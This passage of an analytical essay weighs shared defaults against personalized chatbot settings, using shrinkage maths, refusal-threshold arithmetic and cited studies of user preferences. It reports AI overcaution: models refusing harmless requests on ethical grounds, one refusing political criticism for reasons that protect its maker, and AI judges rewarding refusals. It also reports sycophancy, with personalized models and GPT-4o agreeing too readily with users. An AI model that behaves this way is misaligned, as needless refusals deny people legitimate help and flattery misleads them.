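When a control exists but many people never use it, counting opt-outs can be seriously misleading. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell note that their results don't apply to people who never opt out, because they behave as if opting out were impossible. Suppose the users at 1, 2 and 2 always choose their own setting, and those at 3, 5, 8 and 9 don't know that they can. A default of 2 produces only one opt-out, the fewest possible, but leaves the other four users a total of 17 steps from their peaks. Any default from 5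 to 8 would reduce this to 9. The default is a fixed setting for these four people, so if losses rise in a straight line, the right choice is the median of their peaks alone.

A later section covers how to measure the number of users in this position. The company can't learn which settings they prefer from records of who changed what. It could instead require a random sample of users to choose a setting, then compare the choices of those who had never opened the menu with everyone else's.

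## The case for fitting the setting to each user

The rules discussed so far all choose one starting value for everybody, but they differ in which users they leave far from it. For users who want 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, even the best single setting misses by a total of 17 steps. Separate settings could reduce that to zero if the company knew what each user wanted.

### The average user

Gârbacea's position paper for ICML 2026, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled ratings fits a model to an "average user" who may not exist, and compares this to making shoes in a single size. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, although the minority's preference may be just as settled as the majority's.

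The argument for fitting settings to each user gets stronger when a model has several of them. Suppose the defaults for formality, detail and tone each suit 70% of users. If users' preferences on each setting are unrelated to their preferences on the others, only 34% will be suited by all three defaults (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With six such settings, the figure falls to 12%. A company could therefore choose the option most users prefer for every setting and still leave most users unhappy with at least one.

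At the other extreme, the same 30% of users may be in the minority every time. The default then suits 70% of users and is wrong for the rest in every respect, which is the case Gârbacea singles out. The average user has 0.9 badly chosen settings in both cases, so a company that tracks only averages can't tell the two cases apart.

The pool of raters may also be very small. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one early OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in an Anthropic project about 20 workers supplied 80%. On this view, companies already personalize their models to a small group of paid raters.

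Hundreds of millions of people use these models and seem satisfied, which suggests that a shared default is good enough. Gârbacea answers that they can't know what they are missing because they have never seen a version fitted to them. That is true, but it doesn't show that they are missing much. To find out, researchers have to let people compare a fitted version with the shared default.

### Bounded personalization

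Supporters of personalization generally accept some limits on what users control. Under bounded personalization, users get different settings within limits that are the same for everyone. Gârbacea bases the limits on who bears the effects. Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise mainly affect the user, so the user should choose them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms other people should not vary with anyone's wishes. Sensitive topics and vulnerable users fall in between, and a company may personalize in these cases if it is open about it and lets users contest the result.

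Kirk and colleagues instead divide the decisions into three tiers. At the top, the model's provider blocks illegal content, such as terrorist material. In the second tier, the provider or a developer who builds an app on the model can add restrictions and requirements, such as a house style or a duty to present several views on contested questions. In the third, users choose freely within those limits. No one can override a rule from a higher tier.

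On a dial, such limits are the lowest and highest permitted settings. If the company allows anything from 2 to 8, the users at 1 and 9 each miss by one step, and the other five get exactly what they want. The total miss is 2 steps instead of 17, so wide limits preserve most of the benefit.

It can be hard to decide which behaviors need limits. Gârbacea treats a preference for acknowledged uncertainty or confident assertion as a legitimate difference between people, but also wants accuracy to be universal. A hedging setting can accommodate that preference by removing needless caveats, but removing a necessary one makes the answer wrong. The setting therefore needs a minimum that depends on the question and is the same for every user.

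### Controls, instructions, inference and group defaults

The simplest method is to let users set a control themselves. The company has to store only one number, which the user can see and change. But users have to find the control and know which setting they want, and a menu with a slider for every trait would soon become unmanageable.

A written instruction, such as "keep answers short unless I'm studying", can vary with the task and cover traits that have no dedicated control. It is less precise than a control, because "short" might produce 50 words or 200. Gârbacea adds that prompts can guide a model's surface behavior but don't easily change how it reasons.

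With inference, the company estimates a user's peak from what the user has written, rated or edited. This takes the least effort from the user, but it requires a history, and its mistakes can go unnoticed. It may also be expensive if each person needs a separately trained model. Gârbacea points to a system that runs thousands of small add-on models on one graphics processor, but in *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to store even those for every user. A single dial avoids this problem because the company can save its estimate as a number and put that number in the system prompt.

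A group default gives everyone with the same observable trait, such as language or device, the same starting value. It works from the first message, before the user has given any signal, but it is a poor fit for anyone unlike the rest of their group.

Controls, instructions and feedback leave most of the work to the people whom the shared default suits least. Kirk and colleagues warn that this can become unpaid labor for the company's benefit, particularly when marginalized communities have to do the most. Inferring preferences from ordinary use, or setting defaults by group, reduces that work but leads to more mistakes.

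### How far a few signals should move the setting

Suppose the shared default is 5, and a new user's first reactions suggest they would like 9 best. The company should move the setting only part of the way to 9. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it shrinks the gap between the estimate for one person and the average for everyone.

How far to move depends on how much users differ and how noisy the signals are. Suppose users' peaks follow a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Each signal, such as a request for more detail, points to a value scattered around the user's true peak with a standard deviation of 4, because people also react to the topic, their mood and the quality of the answer. If losses rise with the square of the distance, the best setting after *n* independent signals is

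5 + *n*/(*n* + 4) × (average signal − 5).

The 4 in the formula is the variance of one signal, 16, divided by the variance of users' peaks, 4.

| Signals so far | Best setting if they average 9 | Average squared miss across users, with shrinkage | Average squared miss across users, taking signals at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

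Fully trusting one signal does four times as much harm as ignoring it and keeping the default. Fully trusting four signals is still no better than keeping the default. The shared default is therefore still the starting point, even for a company that intends to personalize everything, and it matters most for new users.

The shared default also matters more on dials where people mostly agree. If the peaks had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the company would need 16 signals, not 4, before moving halfway. If users fall into two camps, a value pulled towards the middle may suit neither, so the company should estimate which camp a new user belongs to.

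Real signals of what a user prefers are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties and assume that each choice matches the person's settled preference with the same probability, that probability is about 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. About one choice in five would then misrepresent the person's preference, and even the accurate choices may have nothing to do with the setting being adjusted.

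### Default pensions by age

The best evidence for group defaults comes from pensions. In 2002, a large nonprofit employer moved from a traditional pension, which pays a benefit based on salary and years of service, to individual investment accounts. Existing employees could choose either plan, but only once. Those who did nothing moved to the accounts if they were under 45 and kept the traditional pension if they were 45 or older.

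Goda and Manchester (2010), in *Incorporating Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection*, compared employees on either side of the cutoff and found that the default raised enrollment in a plan by about 60 percentage points. They then simulated which plan would be worth more to each of 925 employees. If employees were mildly averse to risk, defaulting everyone into either plan would put about half of them in the plan worth less to them, at an average loss of 34–42% of the better plan's value. A default that switched at age 47 would misplace only six people, who would lose 3.6% on average.

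These results assume that all employees dislike risk equally and that the employer knows how much. When Goda and Manchester let risk aversion vary at random, the age rule put 12% of employees in the worse plan, at an average loss of 14%. That is still much better than misplacing half of them. Using other traits as well as age hardly improved the outcome.

Age works so well here because the value of each plan depends heavily on how many years an employee has left to work. Few traits predict the answer length someone wants as well. Among the seven users, a trait that separated the four lowest peaks from the three highest would allow defaults of 2 and 8, cutting the total miss from 17 steps to 6. But if the trait put the users at 1, 3 and 8 in one group and those at 2, 2, 5 and 9 in the other, the best pair of defaults would still miss by 17 steps, and the company would gain nothing from profiling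 its users.

### Gains and losses in simulated tests

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. Most of the methods used reward models, and none were tested on a chatbot in use. One dataset contained five real people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The other two used simulated users, whose tastes were deliberately opposed in one dataset and copied from eight existing reward models in the other.

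The benefits of personalization depended on how much users disagreed. In the Reddit data, at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority on only 27% of the pairs, and most personalized methods did about as well as one shared model. Among the users with opposed tastes, the share of such pairs was 98%, and personalization helped most. Across the experiments, the methods' results differed by as much as 36% when disagreement was strong.

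The method with the best average performance combined each user's data with everyone else's, and did up to 6% better than a separate model for each person. But it only partly helped a simulated user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and a separate model worked much better for that user.

Dong and colleagues tested methods for new users with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per person. One method performed nearly as well as a separate model could with full data. That is encouraging, but someone who rated one answer a day would need a month to supply even 30 comparisons. Giving a new user the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared model.

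Dong and colleagues found that adapting a reward model to individual users also lowered its scores on tests of safety and reasoning, by up to 20%. The large losses came from tests with simulated users, who are perfectly consistent and may disagree more than real people do. Losses were small in the Reddit data, where there was also little to gain from personalization. A company that only changes a length setting doesn't retrain the model, so it may avoid these losses.

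Zollo and colleagues simulated 1,000 new users by giving each a different mixture of tastes from ten reward models. They showed a small chatbot up to five answers the user had liked on similar questions, and its new answers improved. But its answers also improved when they showed it the user's least favorite answers labeled as favorites. Stronger models had written all the examples, so part of the apparent benefit of personalization came from the small chatbot learning to write better.

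When a user's history had nothing to do with the new question, borrowing examples from similar people in a database of 10,000 earlier users worked slightly better than relying on the user's own history.

### What real users preferred

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested personalization on people's own questions. Its 87 participants supplied queries from their ChatGPT histories and facts about themselves. They then compared answers that drew on these facts with answers by the same model that did not:

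| Instruction to the model | Preferred the personalized answer | Preferred the other answer | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only when they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

More personalization made people like the answers less on average, but the effect differed greatly between models. People preferred the personalized answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but not those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had also picked pairs of answers in which memory made a big difference, so the effect on a typical answer is probably smaller.

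When people had a clear preference, they chose the personalized answer 45% of the time, but an AI judge chose it in 67% of the same comparisons. Similarly, *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that four AI judges predicted users' satisfaction with personalized research reports no better than always guessing the most common outcome. A company that relies on AI judges may therefore conclude that its personalization is succeeding when users disagree.

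A longer test also found little benefit. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) followed 40 people who used an AI diary companion for four months. The model received a summary of earlier conversations in every session and, in sessions chosen at random, extra material from those conversations. The extra material raised its accuracy on factual questions about past conversations from 20% to as much as 70%, but users' average satisfaction stayed almost the same.

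Memory seemed to matter mainly when users brought up the past themselves. In 48 sessions where they did, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher if the reply acknowledged the reference. Sumida and colleagues could not assign those replies at random, so something else about the sessions may explain the difference.

These studies tested whether a model should use facts about people, which differs from learning how long they like their answers to be. A company can remember that someone wants a setting of 8 without mentioning their job. The disappointing results for memory therefore neither refute nor support the case for personalizing a dial. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on the LaMP benchmark, but Zollo and colleagues describe most work of that kind as teaching a model to mimic a user's own writing. A better test would have real users compare answers at their fitted setting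 with answers at the shared default, without knowing which is which.

### Is personalization a Pareto improvement?

Gârbacea calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement", a change that helps some people and harms nobody. This is nearly true of an optional control. The users at 8 and 9 can raise the length while everyone else keeps the default, and nobody is harmed as long as the company doesn't then move the default or neglect it.

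Inferring each user's setting can be well worth it on average, but it can leave users whom the default already suited slightly worse off, even if the company gives every signal exactly the right weight. In the shrinkage example, the default is perfect for a user whose peak is 5, and after four noisy signals that user's average squared miss rises from 0 to 1. For a user whose peak is 9, it falls from 16 to 5. Users within about 1.2 steps of the default are slightly worse off on average, and they make up 44% of the population.

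Models also make worse mistakes than this calculation allows for. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that people ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time in one condition, while models did so 6–38% of the time. In one case, a user's preferences for "reunion" and "lively" shifted a model's suggestions for a cat's present towards a party theme. Gârbacea proposes letting users see, correct and delete what the company has inferred, and having the model ask when it is unsure. An override would at least let the 44% return to the default, if they noticed the change.

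Inferring users' preferences raises privacy concerns because it requires a record of what they say. Gârbacea warns that even innocuous preferences can reveal someone's politics, health or finances. Proposed safeguards include collecting less data and training without gathering it all in one place. Letting users set a dial themselves is simpler, because the company needs to store only the number they pick.

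A personalized model may flatter users more, because it has a record of their opinions and, according to evidence cited by Kirk and colleagues, models trained on human feedback tend to repeat users' opinions back to them. Gârbacea fears that a company could also shape users' preferences to suit itself and then take credit for satisfying them. The usual reply is to personalize the form of an answer but not its substance. This works well for length but is less convincing for warmth, since OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed how easily a pleasant tone can come with too much agreement.

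Suppose two family members share an account equally, and one wants a setting of 2 while the other wants 9. If the company infers one setting from their use, it will arrive at about 5.5, an average that neither wants, and more data will only make the company more confident in it. A setting fitted to one person also works poorly when that person requests a document for ten colleagues to read, because the readers' preferences should count for more. Attaching settings to a conversation or project would help with both problems.

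One objection is that if everyone gets a different model, people may lose shared points of reference, and outsiders may find it harder to check how the system behaves. Gârbacea replies that common limits can preserve the shared standards that matter. A company could also publish the range of permitted settings and let auditors test both ends. Differences in answer length seem unlikely to divide society, but the objection is much stronger when a model adapts its account of politics to each user.

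### Shared models and the variety of language

A shared model can also make people more alike than they want to be. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) study this with a mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. Each writer starts with a preferred style, described by how often certain words and constructions appear, and gradually adopts part of the AI's style.

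Let λ be the weight that every writer puts on the AI model's style instead of their own preferred style. With a shared AI model, the long-run difference between any two writers is their original difference multiplied by 1 − λ. This holds even if the company keeps retraining the model on what people write. Retraining moves the common style but doesn't change the gaps between writers. With personalized models, the multiplier is

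(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ),

where ρ is the share of each model's new training data that comes from its own user. If λ is 0.5, a shared model halves the differences between writers. With personalized models, three-quarters of the difference remains when ρ is ⅔, and all of it remains when ρ is 1.

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers whose λ varied. The writers' styles ended up more diverse when each model learned only from its own user (0.171 on a standard measure of diversity) than when the models learned only from the whole population (0.057). The researchers used no data from real writers, and they acknowledge that a common style can make writing clearer. They studied variety in language, so their results don't show that personalized models would preserve a variety of ideas.

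The last part of their analysis considers writers who share a model but choose λ for themselves. Each weighs the benefit of sounding standard against the loss of their own style, but ignores the value others get from contrasting with that style, so conformity is an externality. If sounding standard is worth 3, keeping one's own style is worth 1 and differing from others is worth 1, their formulas show each writer moving two-thirds of the way to the AI model's style, although the group would do best if everyone moved halfway. Giving writers control over the model's influence would not solve this problem, because these writers already have that control.

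## The case for limits that users do not set

When writers all adopt an AI model's style, each slightly reduces the variety available to the others. The choice of how strictly a model refuses requests can harm outsiders much more. If a model explains how to poison a colleague, the user gets the answer they wanted, but the harm falls on the colleague, who may never have used the model. Every rule so far counts only users' wishes or losses, so none gives the colleague any weight.

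A strict default wouldn't protect the colleague either. A default protects other people only when users keep it, as Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's result on externalities implies, and a would-be poisoner has more reason than anyone to opt out. The limit therefore has to be one that users can't change. It is hard to say which settings need such a limit, since almost anything a chatbot writes will bother somebody.

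### Private and nosy preferences

A private preference concerns only what the person who holds it receives. *Aggregation* calls a preference about what other people receive "nosy". Someone who doesn't want strangers to get bomb-making instructions has a nosy preference, and so does someone who doesn't want other adults to read erotic stories. But a bomb could kill the person who objects to the instructions, while a story that someone else reads in private affects the person who objects to it only because they disapprove.

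A vote on refusal strictness mixes these motives. A user who asks for 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 may want cautious answers for themselves, fear what strangers will do with incautious ones, or dislike what strangers enjoy, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that counting every nosy preference can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. He thought some matters, such as whether people sleep on their back or their belly, are their own business even if a majority would like to decide for them. Sen proved that no method of making social choices can meet two conditions for every possible set of preferences: at least two people must each have the final say over one pair of options that is their own business, and if everyone prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too.

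The standard example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of an indecent book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

- Whether Prude reads the book or leaves it unread is Prude's business, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
- Whether Lewd reads it or leaves it unread is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
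- Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it".

Each option loses to another, so society has no consistent choice.

The same conflict can arise with personalized chatbots. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a switch that allows crude jokes. Prude wants both switches off, Lewd wants both on, and each cares more about the other's switch than their own. If each controls their own switch, Prude turns the jokes off and Lewd turns them on. Yet both would prefer the reverse, with Prude hearing the jokes and Lewd going without. The company could produce that outcome only by overriding both users' choices for themselves.

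Some critics of Sen answer that Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will put up with the jokes and Lewd will give them up. Hundreds of millions of chatbot users can't bargain with one another. A company could instead ignore all nosy preferences, which would remove the paradox. But then it would also ignore the wish to keep bomb-making instructions from strangers.

A better solution is to count harm to other people but not mere disapproval. A company would then weigh the colleague's interest in not being poisoned even if nobody voted to protect it, and would disregard Prude's distaste for Lewd's jokes however many people shared it. One drawback is that a large majority may sincerely find something repugnant and still not get a ban. Another is that the company has to estimate harm, which is harder than counting votes.

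### Two kinds of error

A model can't know what someone will do with an answer. At best it can estimate the probability, *p*, that answering will lead to harm that would not otherwise have happened. Let *B* be the benefit of an answer to a harmless user and *H* the harm to other people when things go wrong. If we ignore any benefit to people who misuse an answer, refusing does less damage than answering when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or

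*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose a model receives a million requests about toxic chemicals, each from a different user, and 100 of them would lead to harm. The 1,000 requests it rates riskiest include 90 of the harmful ones, the next 9,000 include nine, and the other 990,000 include one. An answer to a harmless request is worth 1.

| What the model refuses | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total loss if each harm costs 10,000 | Total loss if each harm costs 5 |
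|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 | **500** |
| The riskiest 1,000 | 910 | 10 | 100,910 | 960 |
| The riskiest 10,000 | 9,901 | 1 | **19,901** | 9,906 |
| Everything | 999,900 | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

If users care only about their own answers, they all want the model to refuse nothing. Choosing the default by the median, the mean or the fewest opt-outs would then lead to the top row, as would full personalization. With a harm of 10,000, the total loss in that row is about 50 times the loss from refusing the riskiest 10,000 requests. The formula puts the threshold for refusal at about 0.01%. The middle group, at one harmful request in a thousand, is well above this, even though 99.9% of the people in it have made harmless requests.

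The last column fits a different kind of request, such as crude jokes about colleagues. Suppose a few users will send the joke to its target, and the harm to the target is five times the enjoyment a harmless user would get from it. The threshold is then about 17%. Even the riskiest group, at 9%, falls below it, so the company has no reason to refuse any of these requests for other people's sake. Some users may still not want crude jokes in their own answers, but that is a private preference. For the seven users in the earlier examples, the company would again either choose a default between 2 and 5 or let each user choose.

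A strictness dial moves the model up or down the table, trading one kind of error for the other. A better estimate of risk can reduce one kind without increasing the other. Suppose the model asks about the user's purpose, and the answers show that all nine harmful requests in the middle group are among 900 of the 9,000. The model can then answer the other 8,100, which cuts the number of harmless requests it wrongly refuses from 9,901 to 1,801, while it still answers only one harmful request.

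Thresholds should also differ by topic, since advice about poison can do more damage than a joke. Besides answering or refusing, a model can leave out the dangerous details or explain why it won't help. So if a company knows only how strict users want the model to be, it can't tell whether a user who complains that the model is too strict wants a lower threshold for some topic, a more accurate estimate of risk, or a politer refusal.

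### How people react to refusals

People strongly dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one or a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as lacking access to current prices, won 16%. People therefore seem to mind the moral judgment as well as the missing answer.

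These votes can't show that the refusals were mistakes, because the voters would have received the answers and other people would have suffered any harm. The prompts are better evidence. About 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. These prompts were often about things like lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. The tool can miss dangerous requests, so 70% isn't an error rate, but it suggests that the models could have safely answered many of these prompts. Voters seemed to make some allowance for risk, since refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. For prompts flagged as hate or illegal activity, refusals won 15–17% of the time.

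A refusal can also end the conversation. A model may answer a question on one occasion and refuse a nearly identical one on another, partly by chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did next in such cases to estimate the effect of the refusal itself. Kireyev could measure this precisely for 13 combinations of model and conversation log. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by between 3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. The models are old, and the study didn't measure whether people stopped using the product altogether. Some of the people who left may also have wanted something the model was right to withhold.

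The way a model refuses makes a large difference to how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Giving general information without usable details more than halved negative reactions compared with a flat refusal. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in whether people considered it ethically appropriate, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%. Ratings are therefore useful for deciding how to refuse, but a company that also relied on them to decide when to refuse would treat curious and malicious users almost alike.

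Explaining a refusal also helps, but only partly. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that adding explanations to infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. The study seems to concern a model that couldn't answer, rather than one that declined for safety reasons. Participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, which is another reason not to use satisfaction to decide when a model should decline.

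Companies that use AI judges instead of people to tune a model's strictness may make the opposite mistake, ending up with a model that refuses more than users want without preventing any more harm. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did, with no such gap for technical refusals.

Even the measured refusal rate depends on which classifier is used. In 2026, researchers sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini through both their websites and their developer interfaces. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, *Dual Standards*, GPT-4o classified 18% of the website answers as moderated, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's and 9% of Gemini's answers through the developer interfaces. A different classifier put the shares at 82% for the websites and 58% for the developer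 interfaces. Both found more moderation on the websites, but a claim that a model "refuses 18% of sensitive requests" means little unless it specifies the classifier.

People also disagree about harm, as men and women did about toxicity in the study by Ali and colleagues. If a company set its limits by averaging such ratings, the limits would depend on who was on the panel. They would depend on this much less if the company used records of injuries, fraud or harassment.

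### OpenAI's fixed rules and adjustable defaults

The hard rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* limit how far its defaults can be adjusted. They are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it imposes the highest-ranking rules only when it considers them necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. If two of these rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Doing nothing makes sense if wrongly helping is usually much worse than wrongly refusing, as it is when *H* is large.

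Users can change a lot above the floor. OpenAI wants a model to roast users who ask for it, despite a default rule against abuse. This preference is almost purely private, because the insults are aimed at the person who asked for them. OpenAI also gives developers wide latitude to restrict their own apps further, because it expects overly restrictive apps to lose customers.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The update kept the firm safety boundaries but removed most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

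A company can also make a model less strict in ordinary conversations without changing its written minimum restrictions. Critics had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions unnecessarily or gave long safety explanations before answering. OpenAI designed its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, to be less cautious in such cases, according to Itdaily's *OpenAI makes GPT-5.3 Instant the standard in ChatGPT*. When a question is harmless, this kind of change avoids excessive caution without leading to a harmful answer.

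Age-based limits have a different justification. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, based on their developmental needs. By August 2026, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic roleplay with users believed to be under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) also lists tighter boundaries on sexual content, eating disorders, dangerous activities, graphic violence and age-restricted goods.

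Most of these rules protect the user rather than other people. The argument for them is that a 14-year-old is less able than an adult to judge how a setting will affect them, so their wishes should carry less weight. Many people accept this kind of paternalism for children but not for adults.

The words "believed to be" matter because the company has to estimate age, just as it estimates risk. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system recognizes 90 of them but mistakes 5% of the 900 adults for teenagers. It applies the stricter rules to 135 people, and 45 of them, a third, are adults. Those adults are held to limits meant for teenagers unless they can prove their age. Requiring stronger evidence before treating someone as a teenager would restrict fewer adults but miss more teenagers.

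### Harm or embarrassment?

Critics suspect that companies talk about harm when they really want to avoid bad publicity. They can point to OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, which listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A chatbot that writes a tasteless joke may embarrass its maker without injuring anyone.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models would criticize governments. In one exchange, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 objected that the requested material could put people at risk, inflame tensions and draw it into "sensitive political activities" outside its role. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that some models refused without explanation, while others gave legal, policy or safety reasons. Someone could check whether the material would endanger protesters, but involvement in politics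 has no obvious victim, and refusing on that ground protects the company more clearly than it protects anyone else.

One reply is that companies lose users when their models refuse requests, so they have a reason not to refuse needlessly. Kireyev's and Pasch's results support this, as does OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5.3 Instant less cautious. Competitors are also ready to serve those users. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which allowed the weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts.

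This reply shows that over-refusal has a downside, but not that companies refuse the right things. An embarrassing answer can be in the news the next day, whereas a user whose harmless question was refused usually leaves quietly. That pushes companies towards refusing too much. But when an answer harms a stranger and nobody traces it to the model, the company loses nothing, which pushes it towards refusing too little. Neither the market nor the fear of scandal makes companies weigh *B* against *H* correctly.

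The objection therefore doesn't defeat the case for fixed limits, but it does mean that a company should have to show, for each limit, who would be harmed without it, how, and roughly how often. If it can't, the behavior should be a default that users can change, unless the law forbids it. The company may still choose a cautious default to protect its reputation, but it should disclose that reason.

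### What data would settle the level of the floor?

To set a threshold based on evidence, a company would need four figures for each topic and level of estimated risk: how many requests come from people who would misuse an answer, how often the answer determines whether they can cause harm, how much harm results, and how much a harmless user loses when refused. Existing research mostly concerns the last figure. Surveys, votes and chat logs show how users react to refusals, but the studies discussed here don't measure harm per answered request.

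To test a more lenient policy with an ordinary experiment, a company would have to answer some risky requests on purpose, which Kireyev describes as an ethical burden. The chance variation that Kireyev used offers a partial way around this, because models have already answered some requests that they refused on other occasions. For scams or harassment, a company might compare the reports and account suspensions that followed answers with those that followed refusals. This comparison would miss any harm the company couldn't see, which could be most of the harm.

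The right threshold for refusing also depends on what people do after a refusal. If half of those who would misuse an answer get it from a more lenient model instead, a refusal prevents only half of the harm, and the threshold should be higher. Kireyev and Vitorino's results suggest that some risky requests move to other models. Holding every company to the same minimum limits would prevent this, but Kireyev and Vitorino warn that uniform rules could also strengthen the proprietary models' hold on the market.

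A company needs more data to rule out rarer harms. In the chemistry example, where the harm was 10,000 times the value of an answer, the threshold was about one in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below that, a company would have to follow up a random sample of about 30,000 answered requests and find no harm. If the harm were a billion times the value of an answer, it would need about three billion requests, and a single failure among them could be a catastrophe. For such requests, a company has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether volunteers with access to a model get further on a safe substitute for the dangerous task than volunteers without it. For crude jokes and video game cheats, it could collect enough data from ordinary use to find out whether it needs a floor.

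## Whether preferences over length lie on one line with one peak

An answer's length rarely harms anyone but the user, so a company can mostly set it by what users want. The majority argument for the median also holds only if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each user has one favorite length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length in either direction. Length is the best setting for checking this, because people have compared hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers and the words in each answer are easy to count.

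### Do longer answers win?

*Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic* (Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that shorter answers won 57.9% of comparisons. It describes its data as LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations from April to August 2023. But that description is doubtful, because one of the most common models in the data is a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023.

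The bigger problem is that Bhandarkar and colleagues don't explain how they treated the 30.9% of comparisons that voters called ties. If they counted ties as wins for the shorter answer, then longer answers won 42.1% of all comparisons and shorter ones won 27%, which means longer answers won 61% of the comparisons that had a winner. This is a guess about their method, but it would bring their result into line with larger and more careful studies.

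In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 128,317 votes cast on Arena (formerly LMArena) in 2024 and 2025. They separated the effect of length from the effects of formatting and AI-judged accuracy. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one won 60% of the time. They estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers.

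*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt. Ratings rose by 5.56 points on a 100-point scale with each extra standard deviation of length. A text search of the comments found 24% of participants asking for longer answers and 7% asking for shorter ones, though it missed about four in five such requests. The preference for length was weaker in the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

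The answers in these studies differed greatly in length. Half the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, while answers in the Arena data averaged 800 tokens, or perhaps 600 words.

### Why a win rate can't reveal a peak

Suppose everyone's favorite length is 200 words. Longer answers will win nearly every vote if the models on offer write between 50 and 200 words, but lose nearly every vote if they all write 300 or more. The PRISM participants could therefore want more than 57 words and still object to 600.

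A 60% win rate for longer answers could also come from very different populations. Perhaps 60% of users always want more detail and the rest always want less, or perhaps all users want more detail on 60% of their requests. Training on these votes rewards length in both cases, although the first calls for personalization and the second for a model that adjusts length to the request.

A single vote cannot contradict the assumption of single peaks, because either ranking of two lengths is consistent with it. Researchers need at least two comparisons by the same person on the same request to detect that the person ranks a middle length last. Fradkin and colleagues note that each Arena prompt receives one vote, so collecting more votes in this way would not reveal a second peak.

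Their statistical model also can't represent a user whose preference peaks at a middle length, such as 300 words. It assumes that, on a given prompt, each user either gains or loses the same amount every time the length doubles. A user who likes 400 words better than 200 must therefore like 800 better still, and 8,000 better than that.

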